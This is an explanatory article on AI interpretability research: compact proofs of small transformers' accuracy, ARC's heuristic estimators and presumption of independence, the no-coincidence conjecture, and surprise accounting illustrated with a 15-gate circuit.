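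The table of attention scores in the largest-number network is the product of four matrices, so errors in the matrices multiply, which is worse than if they added. Gross and colleagues separated out the strongest patterns in each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise could change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless.

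However, finding the figure of 1.85 means multiplying the matrices out, which takes too much computation for a short proof. The researchers tried several ways to bound the same quantity with less computation. A careful one gave 5.67, and proofs that use it still guarantee about 67 per cent. Another multiplied together the most that each of the four matrices could stretch its input, and gave about 43. A method that takes computation proportional to the number of parameters gave 97, and the crudest method gave 2,732.

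An error of 97 is as large as the difference in score between two numbers 14 apart. A proof that allows for this error cannot establish which of two closer numbers would get more attention, so it has to count many lists as failures even though the network gets them right. This method gives the 31.6 per cent in the table. An error of 2,732 would be about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, which is too large for any useful guarantee.

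All this happened with four matrices in a single layer. Large language models have dozens of layers, and each one can amplify the errors from the layer before. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why random errors don't build up in a real network, in which case searching longer for one won't help.

### Opening up the MLP

The largest-number network is also an easier case because it has no MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the same standard to the pizza networks, which do have one. These networks average two points on a circle. The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two points' angles, so the MLP has to double it. Earlier researchers had tried every input and confirmed that the MLP does this, but they hadn't explained how.

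The answer was numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle and has its own position φ along the curve. Together, the neurons that share a frequency approximate this integral, in which φ goes once around the circle:

∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the clock's score for a candidate answer *c*. The pizza networks weaken this score when the inputs are far apart on the circle.

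This explanation let Yip and colleagues bound the integration error using only the network's weights, without running it. For the four frequencies in their main network, they proved that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's typical size. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. A bound below 100 per cent suggests that the explanation captures something real. The bound is much larger than the actual error because the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers knew of no efficient way to account for that. The bound covers only the integration step, not the accuracy of the whole network.

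The closer look showed why the clock formula fitted the network's full output better than the pizza formula, explaining 98 per cent of the variation against 86 per cent, although this was supposed to be a pizza network. Yip and his colleagues traced the difference to a weaker wave at twice each main frequency, which researchers had missed even though they regarded these networks as well understood. The wave strengthens the right answer when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where the pizza algorithm fails.

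### Choosing between explanations

A proof can also help to settle a disagreement. Two teams disagreed over whether networks that combine shuffles of cards multiply matrices or sort the shuffles into families. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards and tried to turn the explanations into proofs.

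They found structure that both teams had overlooked. For shuffles of four cards, this structure can be a tetrahedron with a card at each corner. Each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. With five cards, the equivalent shape has five corners and needs four dimensions. The networks had learned sets of points like these corners, and they had neurons for each pair. Because of this symmetry, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer, regardless of which two shuffles the network started with.

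To turn this explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues first built an idealised network that follows it exactly. They had to run this network only once, because the symmetry means the right answer leads by the same margin for every input. They then calculated how far the trained network's scores could be from the ideal ones. The trained network must be right wherever the margin is larger than that distance.

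This guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. The researchers' proof based on the families explanation guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it left out how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication.

Their own explanation also failed for roughly half the networks, where the guarantee dropped to 0. When they looked into these failed proofs, they found that many of the networks did not work as they had thought. Some were missing neurons for certain pairs of corners.

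Experiments that alter activations and observe the output had been less informative. Some of these experiments had favored the families explanation. When Wu and colleagues ran them on a network for which they knew the explanation could not be true, the results still favored it.

A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof can fail if a good explanation is translated poorly into a calculation. Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary with the families explanation, which contains true observations about the neurons.

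### Whether to keep pursuing guarantees

The Alignment Research Center funded the work on the largest-number network. It welcomed the demonstration that shorter proofs offer more insight, which matches a common intuition among mathematicians. But it concluded that the notion of proof is too strict for large networks and that provable guarantees for them are "unworkable as a long-term goal".

Gross and colleagues argue that the difficulties with proofs are really difficulties with understanding, though they do not claim to know that proofs will scale. In their view, a weak guarantee points to a gap in the explanation, and guarantees should improve as interpretability does. This is convincing where a network has structure that nobody has noticed, as the shuffling networks did, but less convincing for noise. If the leftovers in the attention matrices have no structure, there is nothing more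 to understand about them, and the guarantee stays loose however much interpretability improves. They suggest that future work might relax the guarantee from the worst case to a typical one, which is close to ARC's position.

Proofs do have an advantage that is hard to get in any other way. The proofs for the largest-number network divide the possible lists into groups and bound the accuracy on each group. They therefore give a guarantee for any mixture of lists, including one that an adversary has chosen. (They do treat the computer's arithmetic as exact, and the researchers left the effect of rounding to later work.)

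Researchers have continued in this direction. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and how simple an explanation is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the idea to crosscoders, tools that break a network's activations down into features. Some crosscoders trained with an added penalty preserved a significant share of the model's performance even with only the strongest feature for each neuron and example.

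*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate the search for circuits and to attach guarantees to them, such as a guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews this research and reports that compact proofs and verified circuits still work only on small models, because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

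### Estimating the errors instead

If the errors mostly cancel out, one could give up the guarantee and estimate their effect instead. Gabriel Wu did this in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), while visiting ARC. His transformer had the same design as the one in the proofs but took ten distinct numbers between 1 and 64 as input. He estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability it assigns to the right answer.

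Gabriel Wu's calculation roughly follows the cubic proof. For each possible largest number, he uses the weights to work out how the attention scores vary over random lists. He stores each distribution as ten numbers: the average of the lowest tenth of the values, the average of the next tenth, and so on. To combine two quantities, he assumes they are independent, calculates the result for all 100 pairs of stored values, and sorts the results into ten groups again. He repeats this to get from the scores to the shares of attention, and then to the network's final probabilities.

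The presumption of independence is not strictly true here. For example, the attention a number receives and its contribution to the output both depend on the number itself. A proof would have to bound the error this could cause, but the estimate does not account for it.

The estimated soft accuracy was still very close to the true value, at 0.99992 compared with 0.99990, and took about three seconds to compute. For comparison, the cubic proof guaranteed an average of 91.4 per cent for networks that read ten numbers, although those lists could contain repeats and the measure was ordinary accuracy.

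An almost perfect network is an easy test, however, because any sensible estimate of its accuracy will be close to 1. The estimate put the chance of error at 8 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, which is about a fifth too low. Gabriel Wu therefore made the test harder by adding random noise to every parameter, and compared the estimated and true accuracy of 100 of these damaged networks. On average, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high. He measured the true accuracy by running each network on 10,000 random lists, which is normally accurate to within about half a percentage point. Sampling was therefore still more accurate than the estimates for the damaged networks.

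## Twin primes: explanations that are not proofs

Gabriel Wu's estimate treated several quantities inside his network as independent when they were only roughly independent. Number theorists have made the same kind of assumption for about a century. Their results help show when the assumption works, because number theorists can often compare an estimate with an exact count.

Twin primes are prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 5 and 7 or 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture says there are infinitely many such pairs. Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019) traces its current form to Alphonse de Polignac in 1849 and reports that Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 70 million apart. Other mathematicians soon reduced that bound to 246. In 2026, mathematicians and AI systems lowered it to 186, according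 to Chip's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). Nobody has lowered it to 2, which would prove the conjecture, but mathematicians hardly doubt that the conjecture is true because of an argument that takes only a few lines.

### Counting the pairs below one million

The prime number theorem implies that about one in every ln *n* numbers near *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about one in 7 near a thousand and one in 14 near a million. Calculating how often *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime is extremely difficult. But if the two events were independent, their probabilities would multiply, as they do for two dice, and the chance would be 1/(ln *n*)², or about 1 in 191 near a million. Adding these chances for every *n* from 2 to one million gives 6,247 expected pairs.

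The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is 24 per cent too low, and the two events must be related. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but *n* and *n* + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. The prime 3 lowers it. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9, but neither *n* nor *n* + 2 is a multiple of 3 only when *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which happens a third of the time. The estimate therefore has to be multiplied by 3/4. Each larger prime *p* contributes a similar factor, *p*(*p* − 2)/(*p* − 1)², which approaches 1 as *p* grows.

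| Divisibility taken into account | Factor | Expected pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| By 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| By every prime | | 8,248 |
| True count | | 8,169 |

The final estimate is 79 too high, or about 1 per cent. If twin primes turned up at random at these rates, the count would typically differ from its expected value by about 90, so the error is no sign of further structure. The expected number of pairs also grows without limit as the range grows, which is why the argument supports the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes.

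In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) called the assumption behind this reasoning the presumption of independence. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the rule in nearly the same form in 2012, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu don't claim to have invented it. They were interested in whether a machine could follow it.

### Probabilities of 1 that turn out to be wrong

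The same argument also leads to the false conclusion that there are infinitely many primes *n* for which *n* + 1 is prime. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish errors due to chance, which the probabilities already cover, from errors due to structure that nobody has noticed. Because the probabilities don't cover the second kind, even a conclusion with probability 1 is open to revision.

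The structure can be hard to notice. Fermat's last theorem says that the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A heuristic argument treats being a sum of two *n*th powers and being an *n*th power as independent properties of a number. For fourth powers, it gives a 2.8 per cent chance that any solution exists, and that chance falls quickly once somebody checks small cases. For cubes, it gives a probability of 1, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million, though there are none.

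There are none. This would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, but the real reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. The probability of a solution then drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew this centuries before anyone proved Fermat's Last Theorem in full.

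Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The presumption of independence correctly predicts that there are solutions, but very few. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### What a machine would have to do

A proof checker is a program that checks whether a proposed proof of a statement is valid. Christiano and colleagues wanted an equivalent, which they call a heuristic estimator, for arguments like the one about twin primes. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments written in a formal language, and returns a number, its best guess given those arguments. A proof checker can leave a statement undecided, but a heuristic estimator always returns a guess, even with no arguments. It doesn't search for arguments, so someone or something else has to supply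 them. It takes several at once because a later argument may change what an earlier one implies.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. A digit with no known pattern averages 4.5, so the starting estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. With all twenty proofs, the estimate reaches the true total of 78.

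The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have. It should return the exact value of any constant. It should be linear, so that its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles the estimate. It should also respect proofs, meaning that if a quantity can be proved to be at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. Finally, when no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates.

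Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Consider one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint between the best bounds. It respects proofs, but it is not linear. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no statements, A and B. Exactly one of four possibilities must be true: both hold, only A holds, only B holds, or neither does. The only provable bounds on each possibility are 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1. The presumption of independence would have given each possibility 1/4.

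Their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, has a different fault. It often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1, which are easy to prove impossible.

Christiano and colleagues also considered a seventh property, that every valid argument would bring the estimate closer to the truth, but gave it up. In the table of twin primes, the valid correction for divisibility by 2 moves the estimate from 24 per cent too low to 53 per cent too high. Someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could present that correction and leave out the rest. The researchers expect that a person who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. This matters for neural networks, where the arguments would come from an automated search that might favour one answer.

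Using a random model does not avoid these problems. The best-known model, Harald Cramér's, treats the primes as a random set that contains each number *n* with probability 1/ln *n*. It gives the first row of the table, but someone then has to add the facts about divisibility. If people may add any true fact about the primes and treat everything else as random, they can reach whatever conclusion they like. Mathematicians use judgement to decide which additions are reasonable. A formal estimator would have to work without this judgement, which has been the hardest part of the informal understanding to write down.

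### Errors that nobody could have predicted

If a forecaster expects to raise a forecast tomorrow, they should raise it today. Christiano and colleagues built their 2024 paper on the same idea: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of a quantity *Y* given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set taken from Π, then they want

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′)

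The best guess of the estimate after more arguments should be the present estimate. In the square-root example, before anyone proves what the first digit is, the best guess of the estimate after the proof should be 90. The paper calls this iterated estimation. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates also not help predict its error. If they did, adding a multiple of them could improve its answer.

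Both properties require the estimator to make estimates about its own output, which causes two problems. An algorithm could satisfy iterated estimation merely by recognising expressions that refer to itself and treating them as a special case. Any useful estimator would also be complicated, so it would be awkward to work out what it estimates about itself.

The researchers therefore tried to state the idea through results an outsider could measure. They call an estimator accurate if its errors average to zero over a known range of problems. A stronger version also requires the errors to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors.

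Christiano and colleagues ran into trouble with the first problem they tried, which was to estimate the average product of several quantities that each follow a bell curve and may be correlated. For two quantities that average zero, the answer is their covariance. For twenty, the exact formula adds up 654,729,075 terms, one for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. An estimator is supposed to make such a sum unnecessary, but they proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, even for a small and simple collection of predictors. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody expects a fast method for that. They conjecture that every accurate estimator for this problem is equally hard to compute. Estimators that are only approximately accurate can be fast under some assumptions, but the general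 case remained open.

Their second problem was the permanent of a matrix, a sum over all the ways to choose one entry from each row and column. They could get accuracy for three predictors by using linear regression, which fits a formula to many examples. But a fitted formula can be right on average without containing any reason why a particular answer is what it is. So iterated estimation was too easy to satisfy by a trick, while accuracy was sometimes too hard to compute and, even when it wasn't, did not guarantee an explanation.

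### A billion numbers and a thousand tests

The definition of a heuristic estimator allows sampling, so a program that ignored every argument and averaged a thousand random cases would qualify. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants deductive estimators, which work from the definition of a quantity towards its value. In 2026, ARC's Mike Winer gave an example that shows how similar sampling and deductive estimation can look on paper.

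Suppose a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The problem is to estimate the average score of all the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is a little over a billion.

Suppose a researcher factorises 1,000 of them and finds 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with a score of −1, for a total of 40. Sampling divides this total by 1,000 and estimates the average at 0.04. The deductive estimate assumes that each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that the scores are independent. The unchecked numbers are therefore still expected to add zero to the total, and the estimated average is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. In general, if the researcher checks *m* numbers, sampling divides their total by *m*, while the deductive estimate divides it by 2³⁰.

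If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average will typically be within about 0.00003 of zero. An estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times as much. But suppose 60 per cent of numbers had an even number of prime factors for some reason nobody had noticed. Sampling would reveal this straight away, whereas the deductive estimate would stay close to zero until somebody explained the reason. Winer concedes that a deductive estimate could perform terribly.

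The deductive estimate differs from sampling even when the 1,000 numbers are chosen at random, because it doesn't treat the tested numbers as representative of the untested ones. Christiano and colleagues explain why the distinction matters with a program scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell how it works. Sampling gives the same answer for the scrambled program as for the original, so the answer can't have come from understanding either of them.

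A nineteenth-century mathematician could not have proved either of Winer's assumptions. Mathematicians have since proved one of them, that the scores average out to zero in the long run. Winer says the other, that the scores are independent, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. More exactly, the hypothesis implies that the scores cancel out about as well as coin tosses do.

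Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's language model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says that he announced it in November 2026 and that specialists in verification software confirmed the next day that a computer had checked it. The proof has about 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of its arguments. If the proof stands, the presumption of independence gave the right answer here. The proof adds certainty, but for now the comparison with coin tosses gives a human reader a better sense of why the scores cancel.

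### No outrageous coincidences

When a heuristic argument fails, as it did for cubes, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects there to be a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has stated this expectation more generally as the no-coincidence principle: if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, then there is a reason for it". ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates it with the digits of π. If 11 per cent of them turned out to be 3s instead of 10 per cent, there should be an explanation that makes this seem natural, even if it isn't a proof.

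A historical example gives this some support. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave a remainder of 1, although one would expect an even split. Below 100, for example, 13 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. Many decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic reason. The even split applies to the primes and their powers taken together, and the square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave a remainder of 3 to compensate.

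Some coincidences need no explanation. Hilton points out that ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of happening, about ten of them will, and nobody should look for a reason. ARC's claim is about coincidences too unlikely for this kind of selection to explain. The low loss of a trained neural network is one of them, because a network with random parameters would have a far higher loss. If the claim holds, the network's structure contains a reason for its low loss.

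### A conjecture about reversible circuits

Gowers's principle is too vague to be strictly true or false. ARC formulated a precise version in 2023, and *A computational no-coincidence principle* acknowledges that ARC's confidence in its whole programme partly depends on it.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 0s and 1s into a string of the same length, with different inputs always giving different outputs. Suppose the strings have 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

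Some circuits never turn an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten zeros. The reason is obvious for a circuit that flips every bit, since it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. ARC conjectures that there is always some reason for this unlikely property and that a single fast algorithm can check it. The algorithm would read a circuit and a piece of advice about its structure. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice would make the algorithm accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice would.

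ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. But an algorithm could check this well enough by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without needing an explanation. Sampling doesn't work for the new property. If the strings have 300 bits and the test is for 100 final zeros, only about one in 10³⁰ of the relevant inputs to an ordinary circuit would give a match, so sampling would find none whether or not the circuit had the property.

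If the figure were 100 per cent instead of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists believe this is false. ARC's version lets the algorithm wrongly accept a few circuits, just as a heuristic argument is sometimes wrong. Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

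### Hadamard's grids

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts the no-coincidence principle but accepts that it might be true. He and his colleagues went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic reason that seemed about as simple as the statement, though one of the exceptions troubled him more than the others.

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Here is one with four rows:

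| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The Hadamard conjecture says that such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi concluded that ARC was committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He called this an awkward belief to base an AI safety plan on.

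The basic form of the presumption of independence even predicts the opposite. A grid with 20 rows has 190 pairs of rows, and a random pair agrees in exactly half its places about 18 per cent of the time. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among all 2⁴⁰⁰ grids of that size would be about 10⁻²³. Yet mathematicians have known how to build one for well over a century. They also have constructions for many other sizes, and each construction explains why those sizes work, but they have no explanation that covers every multiple of 4.

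Matolcsi had milder doubts about two proven results. One is that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to π²/6, and the other is a formula for the number of ways to write a number as a sum of four squares. He was not convinced that the simplest explanations of these results are as simple as their statements. Without a formal language for explanations, there is no agreed way to measure how simple they are.

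This leads to his broader objection that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without anyone creating a formal language for them. He thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement. By his account, ARC had not got very far and had put the general project aside to concentrate on neural networks. That may be sensible, since a language for networks might not need to cover all of number theory. But it means that ARC's main evidence that explanations exist, the success of heuristic arguments in mathematics, still depends on the judgement of mathematicians.

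### Could the principle fail?

Winer responds to such cases by saying that ARC does not expect every heuristic argument to be correct, but does expect a more sophisticated argument to account for each failure. The cubes and Chebyshev's primes both fit this pattern. But no amount of unsuccessful searching can refute the claim that such an argument exists, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong place.

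Christiano and colleagues made a riskier claim in 2022 by adding a time limit. They wrote that if people chose an unexplained regularity and investigated it thoroughly, they would very likely find an explanation within months or perhaps years, rather than decades. The Hadamard conjecture counts against this, because mathematicians have worked on it since at least the 1930s. One exception does not refute a claim about what is very likely, but the evidence for the claim is informal. The researchers sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find an argument they found convincing for more than 75 per cent. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they could not rule out their own bias.

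The conjecture about circuits is more definite, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that if it is false, ARC may lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction. But disproving it would be very hard, because a disproof would have to rule out every fast checking algorithm. If random circuits rarely have the unlikely property, a suitable algorithm would exist if NP equaled coNP. A disproof would then show that NP and coNP are different, which would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. ARC also suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Hilton says the conjecture would fail if random circuits turned out to have the property often, because there would be no coincidence to explain.

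The conjecture could also be true but useless to ARC. Suppose a cryptographer builds a circuit with the unlikely property, then scrambles it so that nobody can tell from the finished circuit why it has the property. The conjecture would still hold, because a record of how the cryptographer built the circuit would serve as advice. But a researcher who has only the finished circuit would not have that record. The same could be true of a finished neural network, which is why ARC plans to record structure while training creates it.

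The more practical test is whether ARC can turn structure into useful advice in small cases. Winer thinks good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge gain, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

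## A 15-gate circuit: counting what an explanation leaves unexplained

A machine that searches for heuristic explanations needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Researchers can judge a proof by its length and by the tightness of its bound, but they have no rule for trading one off against the other. In June 2024, Hilton used a small logic circuit to explain surprise accounting, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) name for a score that puts the equivalents of these two measures for heuristic explanations on one scale.

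The unit is the bit. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The formula is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, features of the circuit that could easily have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

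### Four scores for one circuit

The circuit has 8 inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and 15 gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is. A NOT on a wire flips the value passing along it. Fourteen of the gates form two halves, which both take the same 8 inputs. In each half, four gates take the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the outputs of those four, and one gate combines the outputs of those two. The fifteenth gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, even though its ANDs, ORs and NOTs look haphazard.

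Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, and 256 tosses that all come up TRUE carry 256 bits.

A quick look at the circuit shows that the last gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Over 256 inputs that comes to 106.25 bits, or 107.25 including the bit that specifies the gate.

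The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each wire that enters a gate in the top half has a matching wire in the bottom half. Where the 8 inputs come in, exactly one wire of each matching pair has a NOT. In every later pair, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. There are 15 pairs, counting the two wires into the last gate as one. The pattern leaves two options for each pair, so specifying the NOTs takes 15 bits, in addition to the 1 bit for the OR.

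With this pattern, matching wires at the first gates always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one of two matching gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are opposite too. If they are the same type, the relation disappears on average. The explanation doesn't yet include the gates' types, so the two cases count as equally likely, and the correlation halves at every layer until it is −0.125 at the last gate. An OR outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which happens slightly less often when they tend to differ. The chance of TRUE therefore rises from 75 to 78.125 per cent, and the second term falls by 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 bits the pattern added.

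The last observation is that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and the other way round. It costs 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. De Morgan's laws explain why it is enough:

NOT (A AND B) = (NOT A) OR (NOT B)

NOT (A OR B) = (NOT A) AND (NOT B)

Swapping the ANDs and ORs in a tree of gates and flipping its inputs therefore reverses its output. The bottom half is the top half with exactly those changes, so the two halves always disagree. One of them is always TRUE, so the OR that combines them always outputs TRUE, and no surprise remains in the behaviour.

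The Alignment Research Center's worked example thus arrives at four totals:

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 bits |

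The pattern of NOTs saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the final step would fail without it. An explanation that included only the last OR and the swapped ANDs and ORs would use 8 bits and still give TRUE a probability of three quarters. Its total would be 114.25 bits, which is worse than the total for the OR alone.

This could be a problem for automation. ARC's 2024 plan was to start with a generic explanation that has adjustable parts, such as a "same" or "different" label for each pair of wires, then use gradient descent to find the settings with the lowest total surprise. A search that keeps only clear improvements could get stuck at 107 bits.

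### Knowing when to stop

A person who says "I see why" usually can't tell whether a better reason remains to be found. We can tell for this circuit because Hilton reported how he built it. He chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, copied that half, reversed the copy with De Morgan's laws, and joined the two halves with an OR.

A circuit of this shape involves 45 yes-or-no choices, one for each of the 15 gates and each of the 30 wires into them. The full explanation imposes 23 conditions on those choices, so about one random circuit in 8.4 million would satisfy it. Its 23 bits therefore match the amount of selection used to construct the circuit, and we have no reason to expect a better explanation unless the random choices happened to contain a pattern. A researcher who had only reached 107 bits would know to keep looking.

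Under the Alignment Research Center's definition, a researcher has a full understanding of a network when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

The score also helps to decide whether a lookup table, a list of every input with its output, counts as an explanation. For this circuit, the table has 256 entries that each had to be TRUE, so it takes 256 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. That total is the same as for no explanation, and much higher than the total for the symmetry explanation. But in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher gives the example of a randomly chosen function, whose outputs have no explanation shorter than the list of them. A lookup table is then good enough, which seems right for a network that has only memorised facts.

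One reader asked how this would work in practice, when nobody can check every input to be certain what there is to explain. The Alignment Research Center replied that a researcher could start from a sample. Suppose the researcher has tried 54 inputs to the circuit and got TRUE each time. On those 54, the OR explanation scores about 23.4 bits and the full pattern scores 23. The researcher should therefore prefer the full pattern, which also shows that the 202 untested inputs give TRUE.

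### Older ways of scoring a description

Statisticians have long added up similar quantities. The Bayesian information criterion scores a statistical model by how badly it fits the data, plus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total message when someone writes down the model and then uses it to encode the data.

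The Alignment Research Center agrees that the basic idea is the same but says the problem is different. Applying minimum description length to the circuit's 256 outputs would yield a simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This circuit summarizes the data very well but doesn't explain why the original 15 gates behave as they do.

The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No general method can calculate this length, and even approximating it is hard. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which tries to compress a collection of puzzles and their solutions into a short program, notes that a full search for the shortest one is typically infeasible. (The ARC-AGI benchmark is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.) A program that prints the circuit would also have to include the 21 random choices in the top half, which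 are irrelevant to why the output is TRUE.

Sophistication excludes such details. It is the length of only the part of the shortest description that captures the data's regularities. For the circuit, that part would be roughly "copy the top half, reverse it and join the two with an OR". This short sentence is close to the explanation a person would give. Surprise accounting assigns 23 bits to the same explanation because it measures how unlikely the pattern was rather than how long it takes to state.

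### What costs one bit

Another reader asked why the OR counted as only 1 bit, since an explanation also has to specify which gate it is about. Specifying one gate among 15 would take nearly 4 more bits. The Alignment Research Center did not address those extra bits in its reply, but conceded that the 1 bit came from a "somewhat arbitrary" decision to consider only ANDs and ORs. The scores compare the circuit with a reference class, here every circuit of the same shape, with each gate and each NOT chosen at random.

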